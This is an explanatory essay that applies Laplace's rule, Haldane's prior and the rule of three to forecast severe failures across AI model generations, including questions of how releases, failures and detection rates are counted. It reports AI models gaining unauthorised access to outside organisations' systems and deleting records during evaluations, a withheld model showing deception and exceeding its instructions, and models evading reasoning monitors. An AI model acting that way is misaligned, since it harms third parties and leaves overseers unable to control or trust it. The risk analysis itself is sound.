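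A uniform prior gives any range of p a probability equal to its width, so the single point p = 0 has probability zero. Bayes' theorem only rescales prior probabilities, so the posterior probability of p = 0 is also zero. Zabell points out that this is far from neutral, because giving "no generation will ever fail" a probability of zero means being certain from the outset that one eventually will.

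De Morgan accepted the result and held that no finite experience could justify a claim about the entire future. The alternative is to change the prior. The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane did this in 1932 by putting part of the prior weight on exactly p = 0 and spreading the rest uniformly. Jeffreys proposed essentially the same rule for finite populations a year later. With half the weight on p = 0, the calculation for the clean record is as follows.

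1. If p = 0, twelve clean releases are certain. Under the uniform part of the prior they have probability 1/13. The record therefore favours p = 0 by a factor of 13.
2. The odds on p = 0 were even and are now 13 to 1, so its probability is 13/14, or 93%.
3. The thirteenth release can fail only if p is not 0. That has probability 1/14, and Laplace's rule then gives a failure probability of 1/14. The forecast is 1/14 × 1/14 = 1/196, or 0.5%.

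The chance of twelve more clean releases rises from 52% to 97%. In general, after n clean releases, the forecast chance that the next one is not clean is 1/(n + 2)², compared with 1/(n + 2) under Laplace's rule.

Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects that the weight on p = 0 is arbitrary and that no data can supply it. The choice of weight matters a great deal for a record of twelve. If the initial weight is w, then after n clean releases the next one fails with probability (1 − w)/((n + 2) × (n × w + 1)). Haldane printed this formula with a mistake in the numerator, which Wagenmakers and colleagues correct.

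| Initial weight on p = 0 | Weight after twelve clean releases | Thirteenth release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 12% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 59% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 93% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.06% |

A large weight on p = 0 is reasonable for some systems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) discusses a nuclear reactor protection system simple enough that it might contain no faults, and gives the example of an assessor who is 70% confident that it has none. A large language model is not that simple, and nobody can inspect its weights and conclude that it is free of faults. The hypothesis p = 0 is also much stronger than the claim that one model is faultless, because it covers every generation the developer will ever train.

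Whether p can be exactly zero makes little difference to the forecast for the next release, though. Putting half the weight on p = 0.001 instead gives a forecast of 0.6%, and putting it on p = 0.01 gives 1.5%. A person can therefore use something like Haldane's rule without believing in perfect models, but they have to believe there is a good chance that the risk is very low in every generation, and they need grounds for this other than the record.

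More seriously, Haldane's prior leaves out hypotheses that predict the clean record equally well. Martin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that if two hypotheses both imply the evidence, the evidence can't change their relative probability. In their example, experimenters look for swans only in Raleigh. However many white swans they see, the relative probability of "all swans are white" and "all swans are black, except in Raleigh, where they are white" stays the same.

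For AI models, the corresponding pair is "no generation will ever fail severely" and "generations are safe until one works unsupervised, and that one will fail". Suppose the first twelve generations were chat models and the thirteenth will be the first to work unsupervised. Someone starts with 40% on the first hypothesis, 20% on the second and 40% on a common p with a uniform prior. After the clean record, these become 63%, 32% and 5%, and the thirteenth release fails with probability 32%. The record nearly eliminates the unknown common p but makes the second hypothesis more probable. Haldane's 0.5% is the right forecast only for someone who initially gave no weight to hypotheses like the second.

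### Starting at 50%

Before any release, Laplace's rule gives a failure probability of 1/2. Critics have attacked this starting point more than any other part of the rule. It comes from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to prefer one. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether anyone would really say that, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true.

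For AI releases, the rule implies that a developer's first model had a 50% chance of failing severely, and that the chance of at least one severe failure in the first ten was 10/11, or 91%. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. With each year of research as a trial, the rule gave the same 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, which Davidson regarded as absurd for an ambitious research project. A prior that is too high at the start also leaves the posterior too high after years without success.

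Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-trial probability, f, from background knowledge. The forecast after n trials without the event is then 1/(1/f + n/v), where v is the number of imaginary occurrences of the event. A larger v makes the forecast respond more slowly to evidence. Setting v = 1 gives Laplace's rule when f = 1/2 and the Beta(1, 99) row of the table when f = 1/100.

The formula also shows how much of the reassurance comes from the record. With v = 1, twelve clean releases reduce a starting risk of 50% to about 7.1%, one of 10% to 4.5%, and one of 1% only to 0.9%. At a starting risk of 0.1%, the record makes almost no difference. So if the objection that 50% is too high is correct, the forecast should be lower, but the record also matters less. A developer who says that severe failure was always very unlikely can't also present twelve clean releases as strong new evidence of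 safety.

Davidson chooses f by looking at how often comparable things have happened. In one made-up illustration, a quarter of hard computer science problems are solved within twenty years of effort, which gives f = 1/61. The same method could be applied to releases. If comparable technologies had a 10% chance of at least one severe failure in their first five versions, f would be 1/46 and the forecast after twelve clean releases would be 1/58, or 1.7%. Davidson calls reference-class arguments fairly weak and thinks reasonable people could differ from the resulting numbers by a factor of three or more. If f were three times higher or lower in this example, the forecast would be 3.7% or 0.7%.

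Whether 50% is too high for AI models depends on what counts as a severe failure. It was surely too high for an early chatbot if the term means an incident in which a model causes many deaths, but it could have been too low if the term covers any case of a model getting around its restrictions. The first-trial probability also has to reflect only what people knew before the first release. Someone who sets f at 1% because the developer's models have turned out to be harmless, and then updates on the twelve clean releases, has counted the same evidence twice.

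### Releases, months and requests

The rule requires a number of trials, but a period of time can be divided into any number of them. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a region for a decade and want to estimate the probability of another decade without one. The first treats the decade as one trial and gets 2/3. The second treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. The seismologists disagree because each way of dividing the time implies a different prior. Before seeing the data, the first gave a decade without earthquakes a probability of 1/2, and the second gave it 1/11.

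The table repeats the exercise for a developer whose twelve releases were spread evenly over four years.

| Unit that counts as one trial | Trials so far | Chance of four clean years, judged at the outset | Chance that the next four years are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole period | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| A year | 4 | 20% | 56% |
| A release | 12 | 7.7% | 52% |
| A month | 48 | 2.0% | 51% |

The priors differ greatly, but the forecasts are close once there are more than a few trials. Sevilla and Erdil recommend dividing time into ever thinner slices and taking the limit. After a time T without the event, the chance of a further time t without it is then 1/(1 + t/T). For the four months until the developer's next release, the failure probability is 1/13, or 7.7%, compared with 7.1% when each release is a trial. They warn that their formula, like Laplace's rule, tends to overestimate the probability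 of events that we have good reason to expect only after a long time.

How finely the record is divided is therefore a minor problem for model generations. They also have a natural unit that earthquakes lack, the separately trained model. Counting requests instead of releases wouldn't add evidence. If the twelve models handled a billion requests without a severe failure, and the thirteenth will handle a twelfth as many, its probability of a severe failure is again 1/13.

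The choice of unit matters much more when usage is growing. If the thirteenth model will handle as many requests as the first twelve combined, Laplace's rule gives it a 50% chance of severe failure when applied to requests, but still 7.1% when applied to releases. Similarly, in Davidson's forecasts, counting researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years raised the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2036 by a factor of two to four, because both were expected to grow quickly.

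One can set Davidson's first-trial probability so that the chance of failure over a fixed period stays the same however finely one divides that period. That doesn't determine whether to count releases or requests, which depends on what causes severe failures. If a flaw in the weights will cause a disaster soon after release or not at all, each release is one trial however many people use it. If disaster requires a rare combination of circumstances, a model with ten times as many users has about ten times as many chances to encounter it.

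## The rule of three and exact upper bounds

Laplace's 7.1% depends on a uniform prior over p. The 95% upper confidence bound requires no prior and has a simple formula for a clean record.

### Deriving the bound

1. If releases are independent and each fails with probability p, then n releases are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls as p rises.
2. The bound is the value of p at which the probability has fallen to exactly 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
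3. Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), and hence p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For twelve clean releases, 0.05^(1/12) is about 0.779, so the exact bound is 22.1%.

The rule of three is a shortcut for small p. Taking logarithms in step 2 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. This estimate is always higher than the exact bound, and it exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability, when n is 1 or 2.

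| Clean releases | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 60% | 45.1% |
| 12 | 25% | 22.1% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three for n above 30. With twelve releases, the exact bound is better.

The 5% is a convention. For twelve clean releases, the bound is 17.5% at 90% confidence and 31.9% at 99%. A "95%" bound can also be either one-sided or two-sided. Bland (2013), in *Detecting a single event*, uses a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end, and so finds the p that makes a clean record 2.5% likely. That gives 26.5% for twelve releases, so anyone comparing published bounds should check which kind they are.

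If one of the twelve releases had failed severely, the bound would be the p at which one failure or none has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^12 + 12 × p × (1 − p)^11 = 0.05

The equation has a factor of 12 because the failure could be any of the twelve releases. Solving it numerically gives an upper bound of 33.9%. The developer would then need eight more clean releases, making twenty in all, to bring the bound back to about 22%. Statisticians call this general method the Clopper–Pearson limit. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) found that none of the other popular methods that don't use a prior leads to the rule of three.

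### The rule in medicine

The rule became well known through "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 paper by J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Its examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits another example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues show up on a scan, that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the old agent's known risk. If the two agents were equally risky, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in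 167 patients. It would take around 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new agent is no worse.

Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons who were reporting zero deaths from the new keyhole operations. They applied the rule of three to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. They considered it premature or even irresponsible to call keyhole surgery the method of choice based on a single series. A bound of 12 in 100 corresponds to about 25 patients, roughly twice the number of trials in a record of twelve releases.

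### What 95% confidence means

Suppose that 1,000 developers each make twelve releases and that, unknown to them, p is 0.3 for all of them. About 14 will have a clean record by luck and will calculate an upper bound of 22.1%, which is too low. The other 986 will have at least one severe failure, so they will calculate bounds of 33.9% or higher, all above the true value. The method fails for only 1.4% of developers, well within the 5% it allows, but these include every developer with a clean record. If only those 14 publicise their records, every bound the public sees will be wrong.

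If p is 0.05 for all 1,000 developers, about 540 will have clean records, and all of their bounds will be right. So 95% is not the probability that a bound is right given a clean record.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, interprets classical confidence more practically, as a measure of how severely a test challenges an unreliable system. A developer with p = 22.1% would have a 95% chance of at least one severe failure in twelve releases. With p = 5%, the chance would be only 46%, so twelve releases are a weak test of a developer at that level of risk.

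### Why 22% is not a forecast

The probability that the thirteenth release fails is an average over the possible values of p, while the bound is the upper end of the values compatible with the record. Laplace's calculation gives both. With a uniform prior, the posterior after twelve clean releases has a mean of 7.1% and a median of 5.2%, with a 5% probability that p exceeds 20.6%. A forecaster can therefore put the risk at 7.1% and still accept that p could be as high as 20%.

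The 20.6% is the Bayesian counterpart of the exact bound. Under this posterior, p exceeds a value x with probability (1 − x)^13. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives x = 1 − 0.05^(1/13), which is also the exact bound for thirteen clean releases. The Bayesian and exact bounds are therefore close, but only the Bayesian one is a probability statement about p.

Other priors give different bounds. The Jeffreys prior gives 14.5%, and Beta(1, 99) gives 2.7%. Winkler and colleagues tried a range of symmetric priors that statisticians might use to express ignorance, and found that the 95% bound after ten clean trials ranged from almost zero to 23.8%. They concluded that nobody could call such an analysis objective.

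They also warn against using an upper bound as a cautious forecast. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Doctors needed to know how likely it was that she really had the disorder, which depended on how often the test gave false positives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Using that upper bound as the actual rate looked cautious, but it made a serious illness seem less likely. It gave her less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, while the average of a posterior based on expert advice gave 5.3%.

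The same thing can happen with AI releases if a developer takes 22.1% as its current risk. A new design with an estimated risk of 15% would then look like an improvement, even though 15% is twice Laplace's forecast for the existing approach.

A bound on p does not bound the number of future failures, because that number would vary by chance even if p were known. Tuyl and colleagues criticise the idea that, after n trials without an event, 3 is a reasonable upper limit for the number of events in another n trials. For long records, they put the confidence in that limit at between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest a limit of four instead. After twelve releases without a severe failure, a uniform prior gives a 96% chance of at most three severe failures in the next twelve and a 90% chance of at most two.

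### What twelve releases can rule out

The table gives the number of clean releases needed to bring the 95% bound below a given level. The third column assumes three releases a year, the pace of a developer that made twelve in four years.

| Level of p | Clean releases needed | Years needed | Chance that twelve releases are all clean at this p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 5 | 7% |
| 10% | 29 | 10 | 28% |
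| 5% | 59 | 20 | 54% |
| 1% | 299 | 100 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 | 99% |

Twelve clean releases can't exclude a failure rate of 20%, let alone 5%. They also provide little evidence for distinguishing between low rates. A developer with a failure rate of 0.5% would have a clean record 94% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% would have one 54% of the time, so a clean record is only 1.7 times as likely at the lower rate.

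Even a developer with a low enough failure rate would struggle to prove it. If p were 0.5%, the chance of 299 clean releases in a row would be only 22%. One severe failure would raise the number of releases needed to bound p below 1% from 299 to 473.

The same arithmetic is more useful for testing a single model, where trials are quick to run. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems that learn by trial and error, calculates that about 45 test episodes without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies Hanley and Lippman-Hand's reasoning to tests in which evaluators try to get harmful output from a model. A bound of 1% again requires 299 trials without a failure, and AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to supply them.

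Kaur also calculates how far a clean result shifts the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. With 520 clean prompts, the odds on a 1% rate against 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds on 0.1% against 0.05% fall by less than a quarter. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. Twelve clean releases roughly halve the odds on p = 10% against 5%, but lower the odds on 1% against 0.5% by only 6%.

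Evaluators can run 299 prompts in an afternoon, but the result bounds one model's failure rate per prompt under the test conditions, not the per-generation probability p. A model that fails on 1% of requests would still fail 10,000 times a day if it received a million requests a day.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If a single shared flaw decides whether all twelve generations fail, they amount to one trial, and the exact bound after one clean trial is 95%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes scenarios in which an assessor who is unsure whether trials are correlated should have less confidence in a system that has never failed than in one that has failed a few times. One possible reason is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, while a clean run leaves clustering possible. If the generations are independent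 but have different failure probabilities, the bound applies to the average of those probabilities, not to the next generation's.

Choosing what to report after seeing the results also weakens the bound. If a developer tracks ten kinds of incident, sees which have happened, and then cites the clean record for one that hasn't, the usual 5% allowance for error is too large, because there were ten chances to find a clean record. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, describe a simple correction that divides the allowance by the number of kinds tracked. With 0.5% for each of the ten, the bound after twelve releases rises from 22.1% to 35.7%. They warn that dividing only by the number of kinds that never occurred is not enough, because that number depends on the data.

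### Very low failure rates

Software engineers faced the same problem with systems that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from the requirement that a civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. A critical system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

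They then consider a test without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive the formula that Sevilla and Erdil later recommended for earthquakes. Under this formula, a program that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. An engineer who needs a million hours but can test for only a thousand must already believe, before the test begins, that the program will last a million hours.

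Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system, in which engineers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

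Littlewood and Strigini also consider an argument similar to the one from a record of releases, that a development method can be trusted because all its past products met their reliability requirements. By Laplace's rule, after twelve such successes the next product still has a 1 in 14 chance of falling short, which is far too high for a system that is supposed to fail at most once in a billion hours. They think even this calculation is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity, and can't say, for example, how much experience with automatic landing systems should count towards trust in a system that controls the whole flight.

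A good development record and a long test together justify more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the improvement to be modest. At NASA, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (1993), finding that standard statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing.

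Cheaper computing has since let engineers simulate very extensive testing. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at the paper, but the doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Some readers had used their argument to defend certifying software without any numerical evidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded instead that people should admit how little confidence they have before a system goes into use.

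One way around the problem is to avoid relying on near-perfect software. The 1993 paper cites British nuclear industry guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 times it is called on. A plant that needs a lower risk must also have separate safety mechanisms.

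## What counts as a release and as a failure

The exact bound and Laplace's rule both take n = 12 and s = 0 as given. For a real developer, these counts depend on how we define a release and a severe failure, and different reasonable definitions lead to very different numbers.

### Counting releases

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of the Claude models the company has offered to software developers, had 38 names in early December 2026. Except for one unnumbered preview model, the names run from Claude 1 to Claude 5, so counting by whole-number generation gives n = 5.

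Another option is to count frontier releases, meaning models that were the most capable Claude available to the public when they came out. The dates on endoflife.date, a community-maintained website, give about 18 since March 2023. The count rises to 21 with three borderline cases: Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, and Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which came out after Fable 5 but belong to the tier below it. The table uses 20 as a round figure and assumes none of the releases failed severely.

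| Unit | n | Exact 95% bound | Laplace's forecast for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number generation | 5 | 45% | 14% |
| Frontier release | 20 | 14% | 4.5% |
| Model name | 38 | 7.6% | 2.5% |

Counting by name instead of by generation adds almost no evidence, even though it reduces the bound on risk from 45% to 7.6%. The 7.6% applies to a single name, while the 45% applies to a whole generation, which has had nearly eight names on average. If each of eight names had a 7.6% risk, the chance of at least one severe failure among them would be 47%. Over sixteen names, as many as Anthropic released between January and November 2026, the chance would be 72%. The 7.6% figure misleads only if someone quotes it as the risk of everything the developer will release in the coming year.

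Since the unit for pooling is the separately trained model, whoever does the counting should settle a few rules before looking at the outcomes.

- Products with the same weights count once, so Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one trial.
- An upgrade counts as a new release if further training has changed the weights. Two versions built on the same pretrained network may share its flaws, however, so their outcomes are not independent.
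- A release counts as clean only after a fixed time in use. Eighteen of the 38 names are still in service and could yet fail. A six-month minimum would leave 27 names and raise the bound from 7.6% to 10.5%.

### Why uses don't count as generations

A model counts as one trial of the process that trains models, even if it serves a billion requests, so a developer can't enlarge n by counting uses. The developer can use those requests to measure that model's failure rate per use very precisely and still not know the next model's rate.

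Failure rates can differ a great deal between releases. In September 2026, Anthropic described a simulated hacking exercise that a model could complete only by attacking systems outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. More runs of Mythos 5 would have made the estimate of its own rate more precise, but would not have shown the rate for the later models.

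Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, because people in the same village tend to give similar answers. If each of n generations has m uses, and the outcomes of two uses of the same model have correlation ρ, the uses are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

As m grows, the effective number of independent uses approaches n/ρ. With twelve generations and ρ = 0.1, a thousand uses of each model give as much information about the training process as 119 independent uses, and a billion uses of each give as much as 120. After the first thousand uses of each model, almost all further information about the training process has to come from new generations.

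### Choosing what counts as severe

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. All four happened during tests of hacking ability. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

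Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers cases such as getting around a restriction on access to data or submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic described their real-world impact as minimal and considered them much less severe than the earlier incidents. The table shows Anthropic's record under five definitions, judged by these incidents alone.

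| Definition of a severe failure | Anthropic's record |
|---|---|
| A model causes deaths | Clean |
| A model breaks into an outside organisation's systems while a customer is using it | Clean |
| A model causes lasting harm to an outside organisation | Disputable |
| A model breaks into an outside organisation's systems in any setting | Not clean |
| A model takes any unintended action on an outside system | Not clean |

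Whether one of the break-ins caused lasting harm is disputable. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic said in July that it had found no evidence of lasting harm or that sensitive information had been stolen or exposed. But in its September account, Anthropic described a model that downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records during that break-in. A usable definition has to specify whether copying data is a harm in itself or only if someone misuses the copy.

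Even if the definition of failure clearly covers the break-ins, s depends on which models we count. The four incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early version of Opus 4.6 and a research model that Anthropic used only internally. If we count only the models that were later released, s is 2. Including the early version of Opus 4.6 makes it 3. The research model belongs in s only if n also includes unreleased models. For 20 frontier releases, Laplace's forecast is 4.5% with no failures, 14% with two and 18% with three. The corresponding upper bounds are 14%, 28% and 34%.

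A count can also change when people reinterpret the same events. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved in misaligned ways, by being reckless and tending to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Under a definition that requires misalignment, s would have risen from 0 to at least 2 without any new incident.

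A broad definition of failure makes failures common enough to count, but the forecast is then about a milder event. If the chance of a break-in was 14%, and one break-in in fifty led to a disaster, the chance of a disaster would be about 0.3%. The one-in-fifty figure is invented, though, and a record with no disasters is little help in estimating the real one. A narrow definition that counts only disasters avoids this guess, but any short record without failures leaves wide bounds on the chance of one.

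### Failures that nobody notices

A "no" in the record means only that nobody noticed a severe failure, though so far we have treated it as meaning that none happened. If people notice a failure with probability d, a release adds a failure to the record with probability d × p, and twelve releases leave a clean record with probability (1 − d × p)^12. The exact bound of 22.1% therefore applies to d × p, and the bound on p is 22.1% divided by d.

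| Chance of noticing a failure, d | 95% upper bound on p | Probability that the thirteenth release fails, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 25% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 44% | 14% |
| 25% | 88% | 26% |
| 20% | None | 30% |

At d = 0.2 the formula gives 110%, which rules nothing out. Even if every release had failed severely, people would have missed all twelve failures with probability 0.8^12, or 6.9%, which is above the 5% cut-off. The last column includes failures that nobody would notice. It approaches 50%, the forecast before any release, as d approaches zero.

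The value of d depends on the definition of failure. People would almost certainly notice if a model killed many people, though they might not trace the deaths to the model. They notice break-ins much less reliably. In two of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the organisations didn't know that a model had accessed their systems until Anthropic told them. If victims noticed a third of such incidents and nobody else was looking for them, the bound on p after twelve clean releases would be 66%, although three incidents are far too few to estimate d.

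The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. In July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases. That search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, and found the January incident in them. A count based on the July report would have been too low, even though the missing incident was already six months old.

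Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Both this search and the first looked at transcripts for signs of internet access, so both would have missed a failure that left no such sign. This makes their overlap an unreliable basis for estimating how many incidents are still missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, but their method requires the catches to be independent. Applied here, it would give an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, or none still missing, because the first search found three incidents and the second found those three and one more.

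The formula also assumes that d is the same for every failure. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. If the worst failures are also the hardest to notice, a bound based on the average d is too low for them.

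Detection may also get worse as models improve. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the models could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A clean record could reflect either a lower p or a lower d, because it constrains only their product. Planting known failures and counting how many the monitors catch would give separate evidence about d.

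### Models that never come out

A list of releases also leaves out models that a developer decided not to release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. A delayed model still enters the record once it is released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) covers one example, an earlier Astra model that OpenAI held back in August and later released.

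Anthropic, too, decided not to release a model, an internal system called Model 2, because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, an AI-generated summary.

Leaving out withheld models is correct if the question is how often released models fail. It is wrong if the record is supposed to show how often training produces a dangerous model. Suppose that a fraction f of trained models would fail severely if released, and that pre-release testing catches a fraction c of these and no others. The failure probability of a released model is then

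p = f × (1 − c) / (1 − f × c)

If 30% of the developer's models are dangerous (f) and its tests catch 90% of those (c), a released model has a 4.1% chance of failing (p), and the developer has a 60% chance of twelve clean releases in a row. If the thirteenth model were better at recognising tests and c fell to 50%, its chance of failing after release would be 17.6%. The developer could not foresee this from the twelve clean releases, because they depended on tests that work less well on the new model.

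A withheld model is evidence both that training can still go wrong and that the developer is willing to act on its tests. Counting it as either a severe failure or a clean release would ignore part of that evidence, so it is best to report withheld models separately, with the reasons for withholding them.

Withheld models can also do damage before their developer decides what to do with them. Fortune (2026) reports that an unnamed, unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since deactivated it. If a developer had twelve clean releases and one internal model that failed severely, counting the internal model would make the record one failure in thirteen and raise Laplace's forecast from 7.1% to 13%. The forecast would then apply to the next model put to any use, inside or outside the company.

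### Failures that would leave nobody to count them

The most severe failure would kill everyone, so no human could ever record one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded in *Anthropic Shadow* (the title refers to reasoning about observers, not the company) that this kind of selection makes risk estimates systematically too low for the most destructive events. People estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions partly from how often they happened in the past, and our past cannot include an event that wiped out our ancestors.

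Suppose that a catastrophe happens with probability p and that humanity survives it with probability q. Those alive afterwards will find a catastrophe in their history with probability

p × q / (1 − p + p × q)

If p and q are both 10%, this is 1.1%, about a ninth of the true risk. If q is zero because a severe failure would kill everyone, then on this argument anyone looking back on twelve releases would find them all clean, whether p is 1% or 20%.

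Teruji Thomas (2024) argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that using the historical record to estimate catastrophic risks introduces no such bias. The main reply to the claim of bias is that survival is itself evidence. In the toy case, where p is either 0.01 or 0.2, people survive to see twelve clean releases with probability 0.886 under the low value and 0.069 under the high one. These are the same probabilities as for harmless failures, so the forecast for the thirteenth release is still 2.4%. More generally, the probability of surviving with a record of s failures in n releases is the usual probability of that record multiplied by q^s. That factor is the same for every value of p, so it cancels in Bayes' theorem.

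The shadow appears only if one takes survival as given, which means dividing the probability of the record by the probability of surviving. In the toy case, this makes the forecast 9.2% if q is 10%, and leaves it at its starting value of 10.5% if q is zero. The dispute is over whether that division is legitimate. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad story suggests that it isn't. Many expert marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

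A very large universe complicates the reply. If a thousand planets each had a developer like ours, about 886 would survive twelve releases under the low value of p and 69 under the high one. Some planet would almost certainly have a clean record in either case, so learning that one does is almost no evidence about p. Our own planet's survival is evidence if we may treat it as something that could have turned out otherwise.

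Treating survival as evidence is easier to defend for AI releases than for prehistoric asteroids. People were alive before the first release and could have assigned probabilities to p without a guarantee of surviving the next twelve. Bayes' theorem requires them to take their survival into account afterwards, so the ordinary forecast stands. The disagreement matters only for failures that would leave few or no survivors. If almost every severe failure would leave people to record it, q is close to 1 and the two calculations agree.

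## Generations with different failure probabilities

Even if releases and failures are counted correctly, the generations almost certainly don't all have the same failure probability p, because they differ in data, scale and tools. The bound and the forecast stay the same if these differences come from accidents peculiar to each training run, but both can change a great deal if all of a developer's models share a hidden cause. Differences that follow the order of release, such as risk that grows with capability, break exchangeability and are a separate problem.

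### Independent draws from one distribution

Suppose that each new generation's p is drawn independently from the same distribution, which has mean m. Before its p is known, each generation has failure probability m, so the releases behave like independent trials with that failure probability. The outcomes are therefore exchangeable, and after twelve clean releases the exact bound of 22.1% applies to m. With a uniform prior over m, Laplace's forecast is still 7.1%. Both figures hold for the thirteenth release if its p comes from the same distribution.

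The table compares three developers for whom m is 5%.

| How p varies between generations | Chance of twelve clean releases | Average p of those twelve, given that they were clean | Thirteenth release fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 54% | 5% | 5% |
| 0% or 10%, equally often | 54% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 0% for 95% of generations, 100% for the rest | 54% | 0% | 5% |

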